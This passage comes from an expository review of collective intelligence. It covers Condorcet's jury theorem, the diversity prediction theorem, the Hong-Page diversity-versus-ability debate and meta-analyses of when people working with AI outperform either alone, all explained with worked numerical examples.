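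Some of these contrasts may already be out of date. Current AI agents can divide a task, assign the parts to other agents and change the plan when a step fails, so the claim that AI cannot reorganise its own work is no longer generally true. Gonzalez and colleagues' claims that AI struggles with "unknown unknowns" and that people are better at open-ended strategic tasks need retesting. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence on combining people and AI comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. Several of their claims about which tasks suit human-AI teams rely on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, which covers experiments published by June 2023.

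Some of the differences in the table would remain even with better models. A nurse's unwritten knowledge of a patient is useful because the model lacks it, and a more capable model would lack it too unless she shared it or a sensor picked it up. Responsibility depends more on law and custom than on ability.

People and AI may also be less different than the table suggests. *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, 2026) concludes from a review of 363 articles that both rely on statistical associations and approximation, and that both are prone to bias and distorted memory. *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* argues that models trained on records of human behaviour already show human-like properties, and raises this as an objection to Gonzalez and Heidari's proposal for AI that imitates human thought processes. Shared weaknesses could lead to correlated errors but don't prove that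 they occur, so a hospital would have to compare its own doctors' mistakes with its model's.

### Tests that take the individual as their unit

Most tests of AI would miss the features described so far, because they examine one model working by itself. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) criticise this individualism in *Unsocial Intelligence*, a survey of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. They find that most definitions treat intelligence as something a single person or system has, and that most tests measure it while that person or system works alone. A developer could avoid one form of individualism but not the other, for instance by scoring a whole team while isolating it from everyone else.

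The philosopher Nick Bostrom is an exception. He compares machine intelligence with the combined ability of all humanity as well as with one person's, and he counts companies and academic communities as ways of increasing intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a field that aims to match one person will probably build different systems from one that aims to match a society. They also suggest that AI often causes unexpected harm because developers tested it outside its social setting. That is plausible, but systems are harder to compare when they are tested in different social settings.

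Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024), in *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, make the same complaint about IQ tests. Someone who normally solves problems with other people has to take the test alone, so the result underestimates what that person can do. Bingley and colleagues would measure the person's ability to work with others, how much the people around them share a sense of belonging to the same group, and how well everyone's goals match. On this measure, a person can become more intelligent just by joining a better group. They propose a similar measure for groups, based on whether members can switch between acting together, in subgroups and alone as the situation changes.

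Gonzalez and colleagues would measure an existing team's speed and accuracy, along with how it divides labour, how evenly it balances workloads and how often it recovers from errors. Two wards with equally accurate diagnoses could differ widely on the other measures, and the ward that recovers from more of its errors is probably safer to rely on when something unusual happens.

Harré and colleagues take a mathematical approach. They count a system as collectively intelligent to the extent that

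Whole − Σ(Parts) > 0,

where the whole is all the information processing in the system, and each part is what one member does independently from one moment to the next. Two switches make a simple example. Each starts on or off at random, independently of the other. If each switch just keeps its position, its present state predicts its own next state perfectly, which is one bit of information each. The pair's present state predicts the pair's next state, which is two bits, so the difference is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. Now suppose each switch copies the other's last position. A switch's own state no longer helps to predict what it will do next, so each part contributes nothing. The pair as a whole is still perfectly predictable, and the difference is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

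The formula detects interaction that studying the members one at a time would miss. It doesn't show that the interaction is useful, since the switches that copy each other accomplish nothing. A test of a combined system would therefore also need to measure results.

### When one machine contains many agents

The contrast between a machine and a group is less clear than it looks in the table of six differences. Harré and colleagues, like Jordan, regard large language models as products of collective intelligence, although the people whose work went into a model take no part in its answers. A product that runs many AI agents at once is harder to classify, because those agents exchange messages and correct one another.

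The idea of a machine made of cooperating agents is older than language models. Melanie Mitchell's program Copycat, which Millhouse and colleagues discuss, solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes aabbcc, what does def become?" Many small agents search the letters in parallel, some for groups and others for rules. When one finds something promising, the others become more likely to look for things that fit it, and no single agent chooses the answer. Mitchell presents Copycat as a model of collective intelligence, although it is a single program.

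Behaviour doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of system either. Hemmatian and colleagues treat all-human groups and all-AI groups as the ends of one range. They report that groups of language models sometimes show patterns seen in human groups, such as conformity and difficulty coordinating large numbers of members.

The remaining distinction depends more on who controls the parts than on how many there are. People in a group have separate interests. Bingley and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to be first author on widely cited papers. A divided laboratory that lets her be first author may suit her better than a united one that shares the credit, even if the united one does better science. Designers of multi-agent software usually try to prevent such conflicts by treating each agent as a component of the whole. One designer quoted by Bingley and colleagues was content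 for the agents to be "myopic, mute, senile and rather stupid".

People also have private information. A company that runs all the agents in a product can record every message between them and copy one agent's memory into another, but a nurse has to be willing to share what she knows. People have legal standing too, so they can sign contracts, own property and be sued. This affects who is held responsible for harm a combined system does.

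A system made only of machines can also differ from a single machine in these ways. If two competing companies sent AI agents to negotiate with each other, the agents would represent separate interests, and each would hold information the other couldn't see. That arrangement would work more like a market than like one machine. If one company ran both agents, it could end the conflict by changing their instructions.

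The ability to refuse is a matter of degree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that many definitions of intelligence cover how well a system pursues a goal but not whether it can judge the goal to be bad. Developers can train a model to decline some requests or to stop declining them. Employees' freedom to refuse is also limited because, as Gupta and colleagues note, organisations expect them to put the organisation's goals ahead of their own. But a nurse who thinks an order is dangerous can refuse it, report it or resign, and the hospital cannot quickly retrain her to obey.

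## Why can a group do better than its best member?

A group can beat its best member if its members make different mistakes and combine their work so that correct answers outweigh or repair wrong ones. Beating the average member is much easier, and some of the best-known results about the wisdom of crowds guarantee only that.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that choose by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. His jury theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another.

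Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The group is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no member does better than 70%. With five such judges the figure is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as more join, because in a very large group the share of correct votes settles close to 70%, which is a majority. When judges are wrong more often than right, majority voting makes the group less accurate than its members. If three judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

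A group of judges with unequal ability may do worse than its best member. Suppose three independent judges decide by majority vote, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time. The vote differs from the best judge's answer only when the other two both disagree with her. They correct her mistake in 3.6% of cases (0.1 × 0.6²) but outvote her correct answer in 14.4% (0.9 × 0.4²), so the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. If the other two were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time, so the others can be less accurate than the best judge as long as they are fairly close.

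A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it doesn't make their votes independent in the sense the theorem requires. Jurors hear the same witnesses, share many of the same concepts, and may sit in the same hot, noisy room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

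Suppose, for example, that 80% of cases are clear, and each judge gets 80% of those right. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because a witness lies convincingly, and each judge gets only 30% of those right. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). But three judges now reach only 76%, and a huge crowd would reach 80%, because it would get every clear case right and every misleading case wrong.

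Condorcet's assumptions of competence and independence conflict here. Across all the cases, the judges are competent but not independent. They may be independent within the misleading cases, but there they are no longer competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension in realistic decisions, and rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups. It assumes that voters tend to be competent, rather than that they are competent in every kind of case. Roughly, a voter's chance of being right must exceed 50% by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Education and deliberation have a purpose in this version, whereas in Condorcet's, adding voters is enough. In the example, adding judges could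 never get the group past 80%, but better evidence that turned half of the misleading cases into clear ones would raise the limit to 90%.

### Averages

When members estimate a quantity, such as a weight or a price, the group can average their guesses. The diversity prediction theorem describes the result:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the guesses

The spread is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose a crate weighs 100 kg and three people guess 90, 108 and 114. Their average is 104, so its squared error is 16. The individual squared errors are 100, 64 and 196, which average 120. The guesses are 14, 4 and 10 away from 104, so the spread is (196 + 16 + 100) / 3 = 104. Subtracting the spread from the average individual squared error gives 120 − 104 = 16, consistent with the theorem. The group's average is off by 4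 kg, half the 8 kg error of the best individual guess.

The proof starts from the fact that the error of any guess is its difference from the group's average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross terms cancel over the whole group because differences from an average add up to zero. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this is a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

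The theorem holds whether or not the members are independent or competent. Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average squared error. But it can easily be larger than the best member's. If the three guesses had been 101, 110 and 119, the average would have missed by 10 kg and the best guess by only 1 kg. The group beat its best member in the first case because some people guessed too low and others too high.

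Under the equation, a more varied group can still be less accurate, because changing the guesses to increase the spread usually changes the average squared error as well. If the person who guessed 108 had said 138, the spread would have risen from 104 to 384, and the squared error of the average would have risen from 16 to 196. Romaniega criticises a lecture in which the economist Scott Page attributed the madness of crowds to like-minded people who are all wrong. A crowd can also fail badly while its members disagree widely. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warns that choosing the three people who disagree most makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

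### Errors that members share

The diversity prediction theorem describes a set of guesses once the truth is known, but someone putting a group together needs to know in advance how much averaging is likely to help. This depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

Suppose each member's error averages zero over many questions and has a standard deviation of s, which measures its typical size. Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Adding up n errors gives a total with variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

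variance = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The part of the error that members don't share, (1 − r)/n, shrinks as the group grows, but the shared part, r, doesn't. With s = 10, the standard deviation of the average is:

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

A hundred members whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 do about as well as three independent ones, and adding nine hundred more makes almost no difference. The formula can also understate the group's error, because it assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If everyone tends to guess 5 kg too high, the average will tend to be 5 kg too high, however many people join.

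This is why copies of one AI model add little. If a model always gives the same answer to the same scan, r is 1 and a hundred copies are no better than one. Many models choose their output partly at random, so voting or averaging across repeated runs can remove some of the random error. But the copies still tend to repeat mistakes that came from their shared training. Copies are more useful as extra workers, for example when each reads a different scan. A hospital that wants a second opinion needs a person or another model that makes different mistakes.

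### Diverse problem solvers and able ones

When people solve a problem together, instead of only submitting answers to be voted on or averaged, one person can continue from where another got stuck. Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that this can make a diverse group better than a group of the best individual problem solvers.

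Romaniega gives a small example of their model, shown here with the values as percentages. The example has four possible solutions, A to D, and the table lists where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start (value) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25) | B | A | B |
| B (50) | B | C | B |
| C (75) | D | C | C |
| D (100) | D | D | D |

Solver 1 reaches an average value of 75 across the four starting points, and Solvers 2 and 3 each reach 68.75. Two copies of Solver 1 do no better than one, because both get stuck at B. But Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach the best solution, D. From A, Solver 1 moves to B, Solver 2 moves on to C, and Solver 1 moves from there to D. Solver 3 has the same average as Solver 2 and also differs from Solver 1, but it adds nothing because it gets stuck at B too, and a new member helps only if it can move when the others can't.

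Hong and Page tested the idea in a simulation with 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points at those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three steps led to one. The next solver continued from there, and the group finished when no member could find a higher value.

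With step sizes up to 12, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 over 50 trials, while groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. With step sizes up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. The best solvers tended to use the same step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. They were also hardly better than the rest. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing solvers at random added variety with little loss of ability.

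Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that:

- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- no solver always finds the best solution;
- at every other solution, at least one solver can find an improvement;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

They claimed that, under these assumptions, there is some group size at which a random group will beat a group of the best individuals from a large enough pool.

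Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem is false as stated, because it also needs every solution to have a different value, and that it becomes trivial once corrected. She explained the proof with a die whose faces stand for six different solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best solution. Picking the fifty best solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly give fifty copies of the best one, which sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares a group containing everybody with many copies of one member. An employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants, so Thompson concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring.

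Her objection is a good one when applied to people. The comparison is less artificial for software, since a company can run fifty copies of its best program. But the company would still have to check the other assumptions, and an AI model can make a solution worse.

Thompson also thought that the random groups in the simulation succeeded because they were random. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing two solvers' lists position by position. When Thompson chose groups to maximize this measure, they did worse than the median random group.

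*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses most of her criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but credits her discussion of randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends diversity as the explanation and calls for clearer ways to measure it. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) give the most convincing reply on randomness in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page's measure treats the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step sizes as possible. These groups, which involved no randomness, beat the random ones.

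The same researchers found a more serious limit on the original claim. They first repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But the values around the circle were random, so the "best" solvers had mostly been lucky and had no advantage on a new circle. Grim and colleagues then made neighbouring points more alike, as they would be in a problem where small improvements lead towards a good solution. Ability now carried over from one problem to another, and once neighbouring points were similar enough, the best solvers won by a small margin. When the researchers allowed a wider range of step sizes, the random groups did better again.

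*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives a similar account, in which experts are too much alike only if the problem is rugged enough and there are many possible ways to search. Romaniega dropped Hong and Page's assumption that nobody makes a solution worse. In his version, two members can keep undoing each other's changes, and the group then settles for the solution it has. A single mistake by one member is enough for the varied group to lose to an abler, more uniform one. His theorem depends on its assumptions as much as theirs does, but people do undo one another's work, which Hong and Page's model leaves out.

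The simulations show that a varied group can win and how, but not how often real groups do. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which repeated and analysed Hong and Page's models, reaches much the same conclusion. The kind of task probably matters a great deal. According to earlier research summarised in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate quantities, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

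### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

The models above treat members as guesses or search rules, but people in groups also have to listen, take turns and share out work. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether some groups are better at this in general. They used the methods of intelligence testing to look for a single factor, which Woolley calls "collective intelligence".

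The researchers tested 699 people in two studies, with 40 groups of three in the first and 152 groups of two to five in the second. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, joint moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which they called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as a general factor explains in tests of individuals. In the first study, c also predicted how well a group would play draughts against a computer.

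The members' own intelligence told the researchers surprisingly little about c. Its correlation with their average intelligence was 0.15, and with the most intelligent member's score 0.19. Three other measures did somewhat better:

- **Social sensitivity** had a correlation of 0.26 with c. The researchers measured it by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes.
- **Uneven conversation** had a correlation of −0.41, so groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores.
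- **The proportion of women** had a correlation of 0.23, which the researchers attributed largely to women's higher scores on the test with the photographs.

These relationships are modest. A correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 7% of the variation, and none of the three shows that changing a group's membership or habits would make it more intelligent.

*Smart Groups of Smart People* (Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, 2017) reported very different results from three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between the groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. That year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the published evidence and thought the case for a single factor was weak. They pointed out that a few groups making little effort on every task could produce a similar pattern.

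Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) responded with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, which covered 22 studies, 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. They again found a general factor, c, and it predicted performance on tasks not used to calculate it. How members worked together predicted c better than their individual skill did. The proportion of women also predicted c, through members' average social perceptiveness.

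The larger sample makes it hard to dismiss the factor as an accident of the 2010 data. It doesn't fully settle the dispute over individual intelligence, partly because Woolley and Malone worked on both papers, so a large analysis by researchers with no stake in the result would be useful. Also, c compares groups with one another, so a group could score higher than most and still do worse than its best member would have alone.

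### When members see one another's answers

Conversation helps people share what they know, but it can also make their errors more alike. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw nobody else's answers, some saw the average, and some saw everyone's.

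The students who saw other people's answers became more confident and their estimates moved closer together, but their collective estimate didn't become more accurate. The narrower range could also mislead an outsider, because the truth was more likely to lie near its edge or outside it.

The three guesses about the crate show how this can happen. Suppose the people who guessed 90, 108 and 114 learn that the average is 104, and each moves three-quarters of the way towards it. Their new guesses are 100.5, 105 and 106.5. The spread falls from 104 to 6.5, and the members' average squared error falls from 120 to 22.5, so most of them can reasonably feel they have learned something. But the average is still 104, and all three guesses are now too high, so their range no longer includes the true weight.

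Hemmatian and colleagues say the experiment showed that social influence raises collective error. This is stronger than the original finding, which was that diversity fell and the collective estimate did not improve.

Later experiments found that influence can help if the more accurate people have more of it. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that groups became more accurate after exchanging estimates when no member was more central than the others. People whose first guesses were good tended to change them less. For example, if the true weight is 100 and three people guess 101, 110 and 119, their average is 110. If the first person stays at 101 while the third moves halfway to the average, to 114.5, the new average is 108.5, which is closer to the true weight. When one person was at the centre of the network, the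 group tended to follow them, whether or not they were right.

Keeping discussions separate also helps. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. Members of a group could correct one another, and because the groups talked separately, one group's mistake could not spread to the others.

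In *Adaptive Social Networks Promote the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues let people choose whom to follow. When participants could see how well others had done, they shifted their attention towards the accurate ones, and the group's estimates became more accurate than those of its best member. The benefit depended on this feedback, which many real groups don't get quickly because it may take months to learn whether a diagnosis or a forecast was right.

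## When does a person working with an AI system do better than either alone?

A person working with an AI system usually does better than the person would alone. On average, though, the two together do worse than the better of them does alone. In experiments, the pair has been more likely to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI.

### What 106 experiments found

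A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126, and gave 370 separate comparisons.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which divides a difference between two averages by how much individual scores vary:

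g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

The baseline is the person alone for augmentation, and the better of the person and the AI for synergy. J is a correction factor slightly below 1, used because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference. Suppose 20 people working alone classify 70% of images correctly on average, 20 others with an AI's help classify 76% correctly, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10 points. J is about 0.98 here, so g = 0.98 × 6/10 = 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the same gain would give a g of 0.29, so a value of g doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points.

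| Comparisons | Number | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The 95% confidence interval for overall synergy runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall. (When the person is stronger, augmentation and synergy are the same comparison. The table gives 0.40 and 0.46 only because of how the statistical model pools the data, and a separate analysis of those 121 comparisons gave 0.39 for both.)

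The overall figure for synergy depends heavily on which experiments researchers ran. The AI was stronger in about two-thirds of the comparisons. If the proportions had been reversed, a simple weighted average would have been about +0.13. Results also varied widely between experiments. In decision tasks, 140 of 315 accuracy comparisons showed some synergy, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular hospital or office.

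In decision tasks, people chose among fixed options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation suits human-AI combinations because it mixes work that needs human insight with routine filling-in that an AI does well. The evidence is thin, because there were only 34 comparisons for creation tasks and the interval for synergy, from −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero. The AI also seems to have been the weaker partner in most of these tasks, since the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by 0.52. The apparent advantage of creation tasks may therefore come partly from the human being the stronger partner, and language models write much better now than they did when these experiments ended in 2023.

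### Fake reviews and birds

One set of experiments shows the effect of relative ability unusually clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in two different tasks. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds from photographs. They drew participants from the same pool and showed them the AI's answer in the same way. Some participants also read a note about where the AI tended to fail, for example that it was only 20% accurate on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Vaccaro and colleagues give these results:

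| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Together minus the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points |

The AI helped people in both tasks, but only the bird results show synergy. Synergy was possible on the reviews too. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds.

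The difference came from cases where only the person or only the AI was right. On the same assumption, and if people kept every answer they and the AI agreed on, they reached the right answer in about 86% of these cases for birds but only about 60% for reviews. Always following the AI would have given the right answer in 69% of these review cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. In the bird experiment, the AI often confused cactus wrens with house wrens, and someone who knows the two birds can spot that mistake. Someone who detects fake reviews only slightly better than chance has little basis for judging whether the AI is right.

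This is a hypothesis, and a simpler one could explain the same pattern. People may just tend to keep their own answers, which helps when they are more accurate than the AI and hurts when they are less accurate. Suppose that in both tasks they switch to the AI's answer 60% of the time when it is right and they are wrong, and 20% of the time when it is wrong and they are right. They would then be equally good at judging advice about reviews and about birds, but they would get 85% of the birds right, more than either partner alone, and 72% of the reviews, slightly less than the AI alone.

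The actual results were further apart than 85% and 72%, so better judgment of the advice may also have contributed. The experiment had only 22 to 25 people in each group, too few to separate the two explanations. Both explanations assume that a person makes the final decision, as people did in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. They don't cover systems that combine the two answers by a fixed statistical rule.

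### The same comparison for generative AI

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis classified or predicted things instead of generating text or images. In their October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments with generative AI, so the two analyses share almost no studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53. Synergy was again negative, at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18.

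The synergy result comes from only the 171 of 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, that included the AI working alone. The rest can show that a chatbot helped people write better reports, but not whether it would have written better ones on its own. Those 171 comparisons come from 54 experiments and may not be typical. For instance, researchers may be more likely to test an AI alone when they already expect it to do well. Excluding eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

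In the 2024 analysis, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in early 2023. The analysis called this a potential sign of progress, but the negative result for generative AI gives little reason to think that the progress continued.

The update also found more augmentation and more synergy when people and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only four such comparisons, from three experiments, and they show that it matters who does which part. In one experiment, physiotherapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on particular features, and the AI then produced the assessment. This was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited an AI's draft summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored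 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch, perhaps because the weaker partner wrote the first draft. The third experiment sent each image to either the AI or a person, which raises separate questions about how to route cases.

In the update, the link with division of labour is only an association. Experiments that divide the work may also use better AI, easier tasks or more skilled people. The analysis also covered many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. The p-value for synergy was 0.031, and when several tests are run, at least one can easily give a value that low by chance.

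A further uncertainty comes from the method, because AI agents did nearly all the work of the review:

1. The researchers assembled 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews.
2. A search program added papers that cited the included studies or that those studies cited, which brought the total to 15,495.
3. One language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers.
4. A second model read the full papers, accepted 420 and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants.
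5. The system repeats the search on a schedule, so the totals on its public website will change.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each of the main steps and had a model from another developer check 30 more. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But even if a random sample of 30 papers contained no errors, up to about 10% of all the papers, or about 42 of the 420, could still contain one. The researchers also acknowledge that models from different developers may make similar mistakes, which would make their agreement less reassuring than it looks.

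### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 original studies and found that only 10 gave outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after they make a decision. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a participant in such a session sees about three of its mistakes and, without feedback, doesn't find out which they were.

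Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

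In the bottom row, explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. An explanation may sound just as convincing when the AI is wrong, and feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation tend to come with wrong answers.

The intervals are wide, though, and only the one for explanations without feedback clearly excludes zero. The positive figure of 0.30 rests on 24 comparisons from four studies, so it is compatible with no synergy. There is somewhat better evidence that feedback makes a difference when the AI gives explanations. The estimated difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

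None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, people and AI systems. Any of these differences could explain the result. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each characteristic recorded in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. This makes those characteristics less likely explanations, but differences that nobody recorded could still account for the result.

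In three datasets that recorded each decision in order, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had some useful information about how well it was doing. Following a better AI more often only brings the pair closer to the AI's level, and to do better than the AI, people have to learn which of its answers to reject.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory, and it often comes late or not at all. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient who moved away. Berger and colleagues accept that slow or unreliable feedback hinders learning, so their argument applies best to work where the right answer soon becomes clear.

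### Do explanations help?

The three analyses seem to differ in their findings on AI explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to synergy, which averaged −0.25 with them and −0.21 without. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with greater augmentation. Berger and colleagues linked them to positive or negative synergy, depending on feedback.

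The first and third findings are compatible, because an average over comparisons with and without feedback would hide the difference between them. Of the 172 comparisons with explanations, 148 had no feedback, so these mostly determine the average. Weighting Berger and colleagues' two estimates by the number of comparisons in each condition gives (24 × 0.30 − 148 × 0.31) / 172 = −0.22, close to the 2024 figure.

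The second finding is about augmentation, which can rise without synergy. In the earlier example, the doctor got 86% of scans right with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. If explanations lead her to accept nearly everything the model suggests, she might reach 89%. This would increase augmentation, but she would still do slightly worse than the model and be less likely to catch its mistakes. Explanations have also changed, because a language model can give its reasons in fluent sentences and answer questions about them, which the older systems in the 2024 analysis mostly could not do.

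To separate the effects of explanations and feedback, researchers would need to randomly assign people working with the same AI on the same task to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. They would also need people working alone, some with feedback and some without, because feedback can improve a person's own skill and researchers should not credit that gain to the collaboration. Everyone would finish with new cases and no feedback, to show what they had learned.

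If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help people reject the AI's wrong answers only in the group with feedback. If explanations just make people more trusting, both groups should accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The researchers should repeat the test on a task where people are better than the AI and on one where they are worse, since relative ability had the largest effect in the 2024 results.

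The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of g = 0.3 between two groups, researchers need about 175 people in each. To detect whether feedback changes the effect of explanations by that much, they need about 350 people in each group.

### An AI in place of a colleague

Berger and colleagues coded all 370 comparisons in the 2024 analysis as coming from laboratory or online studies in which people did one task at a time. Two larger experiments are closer to ordinary office work and compare an AI with a human colleague.

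*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, working paper 2025, journal version June 2026) reports on a one-day workshop for 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. The participants worked on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on the language model GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored each proposal's quality without knowing which group it came from.

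Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised the score by about 0.15, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.242). Adding a second person to someone who already had AI barely changed the average score.

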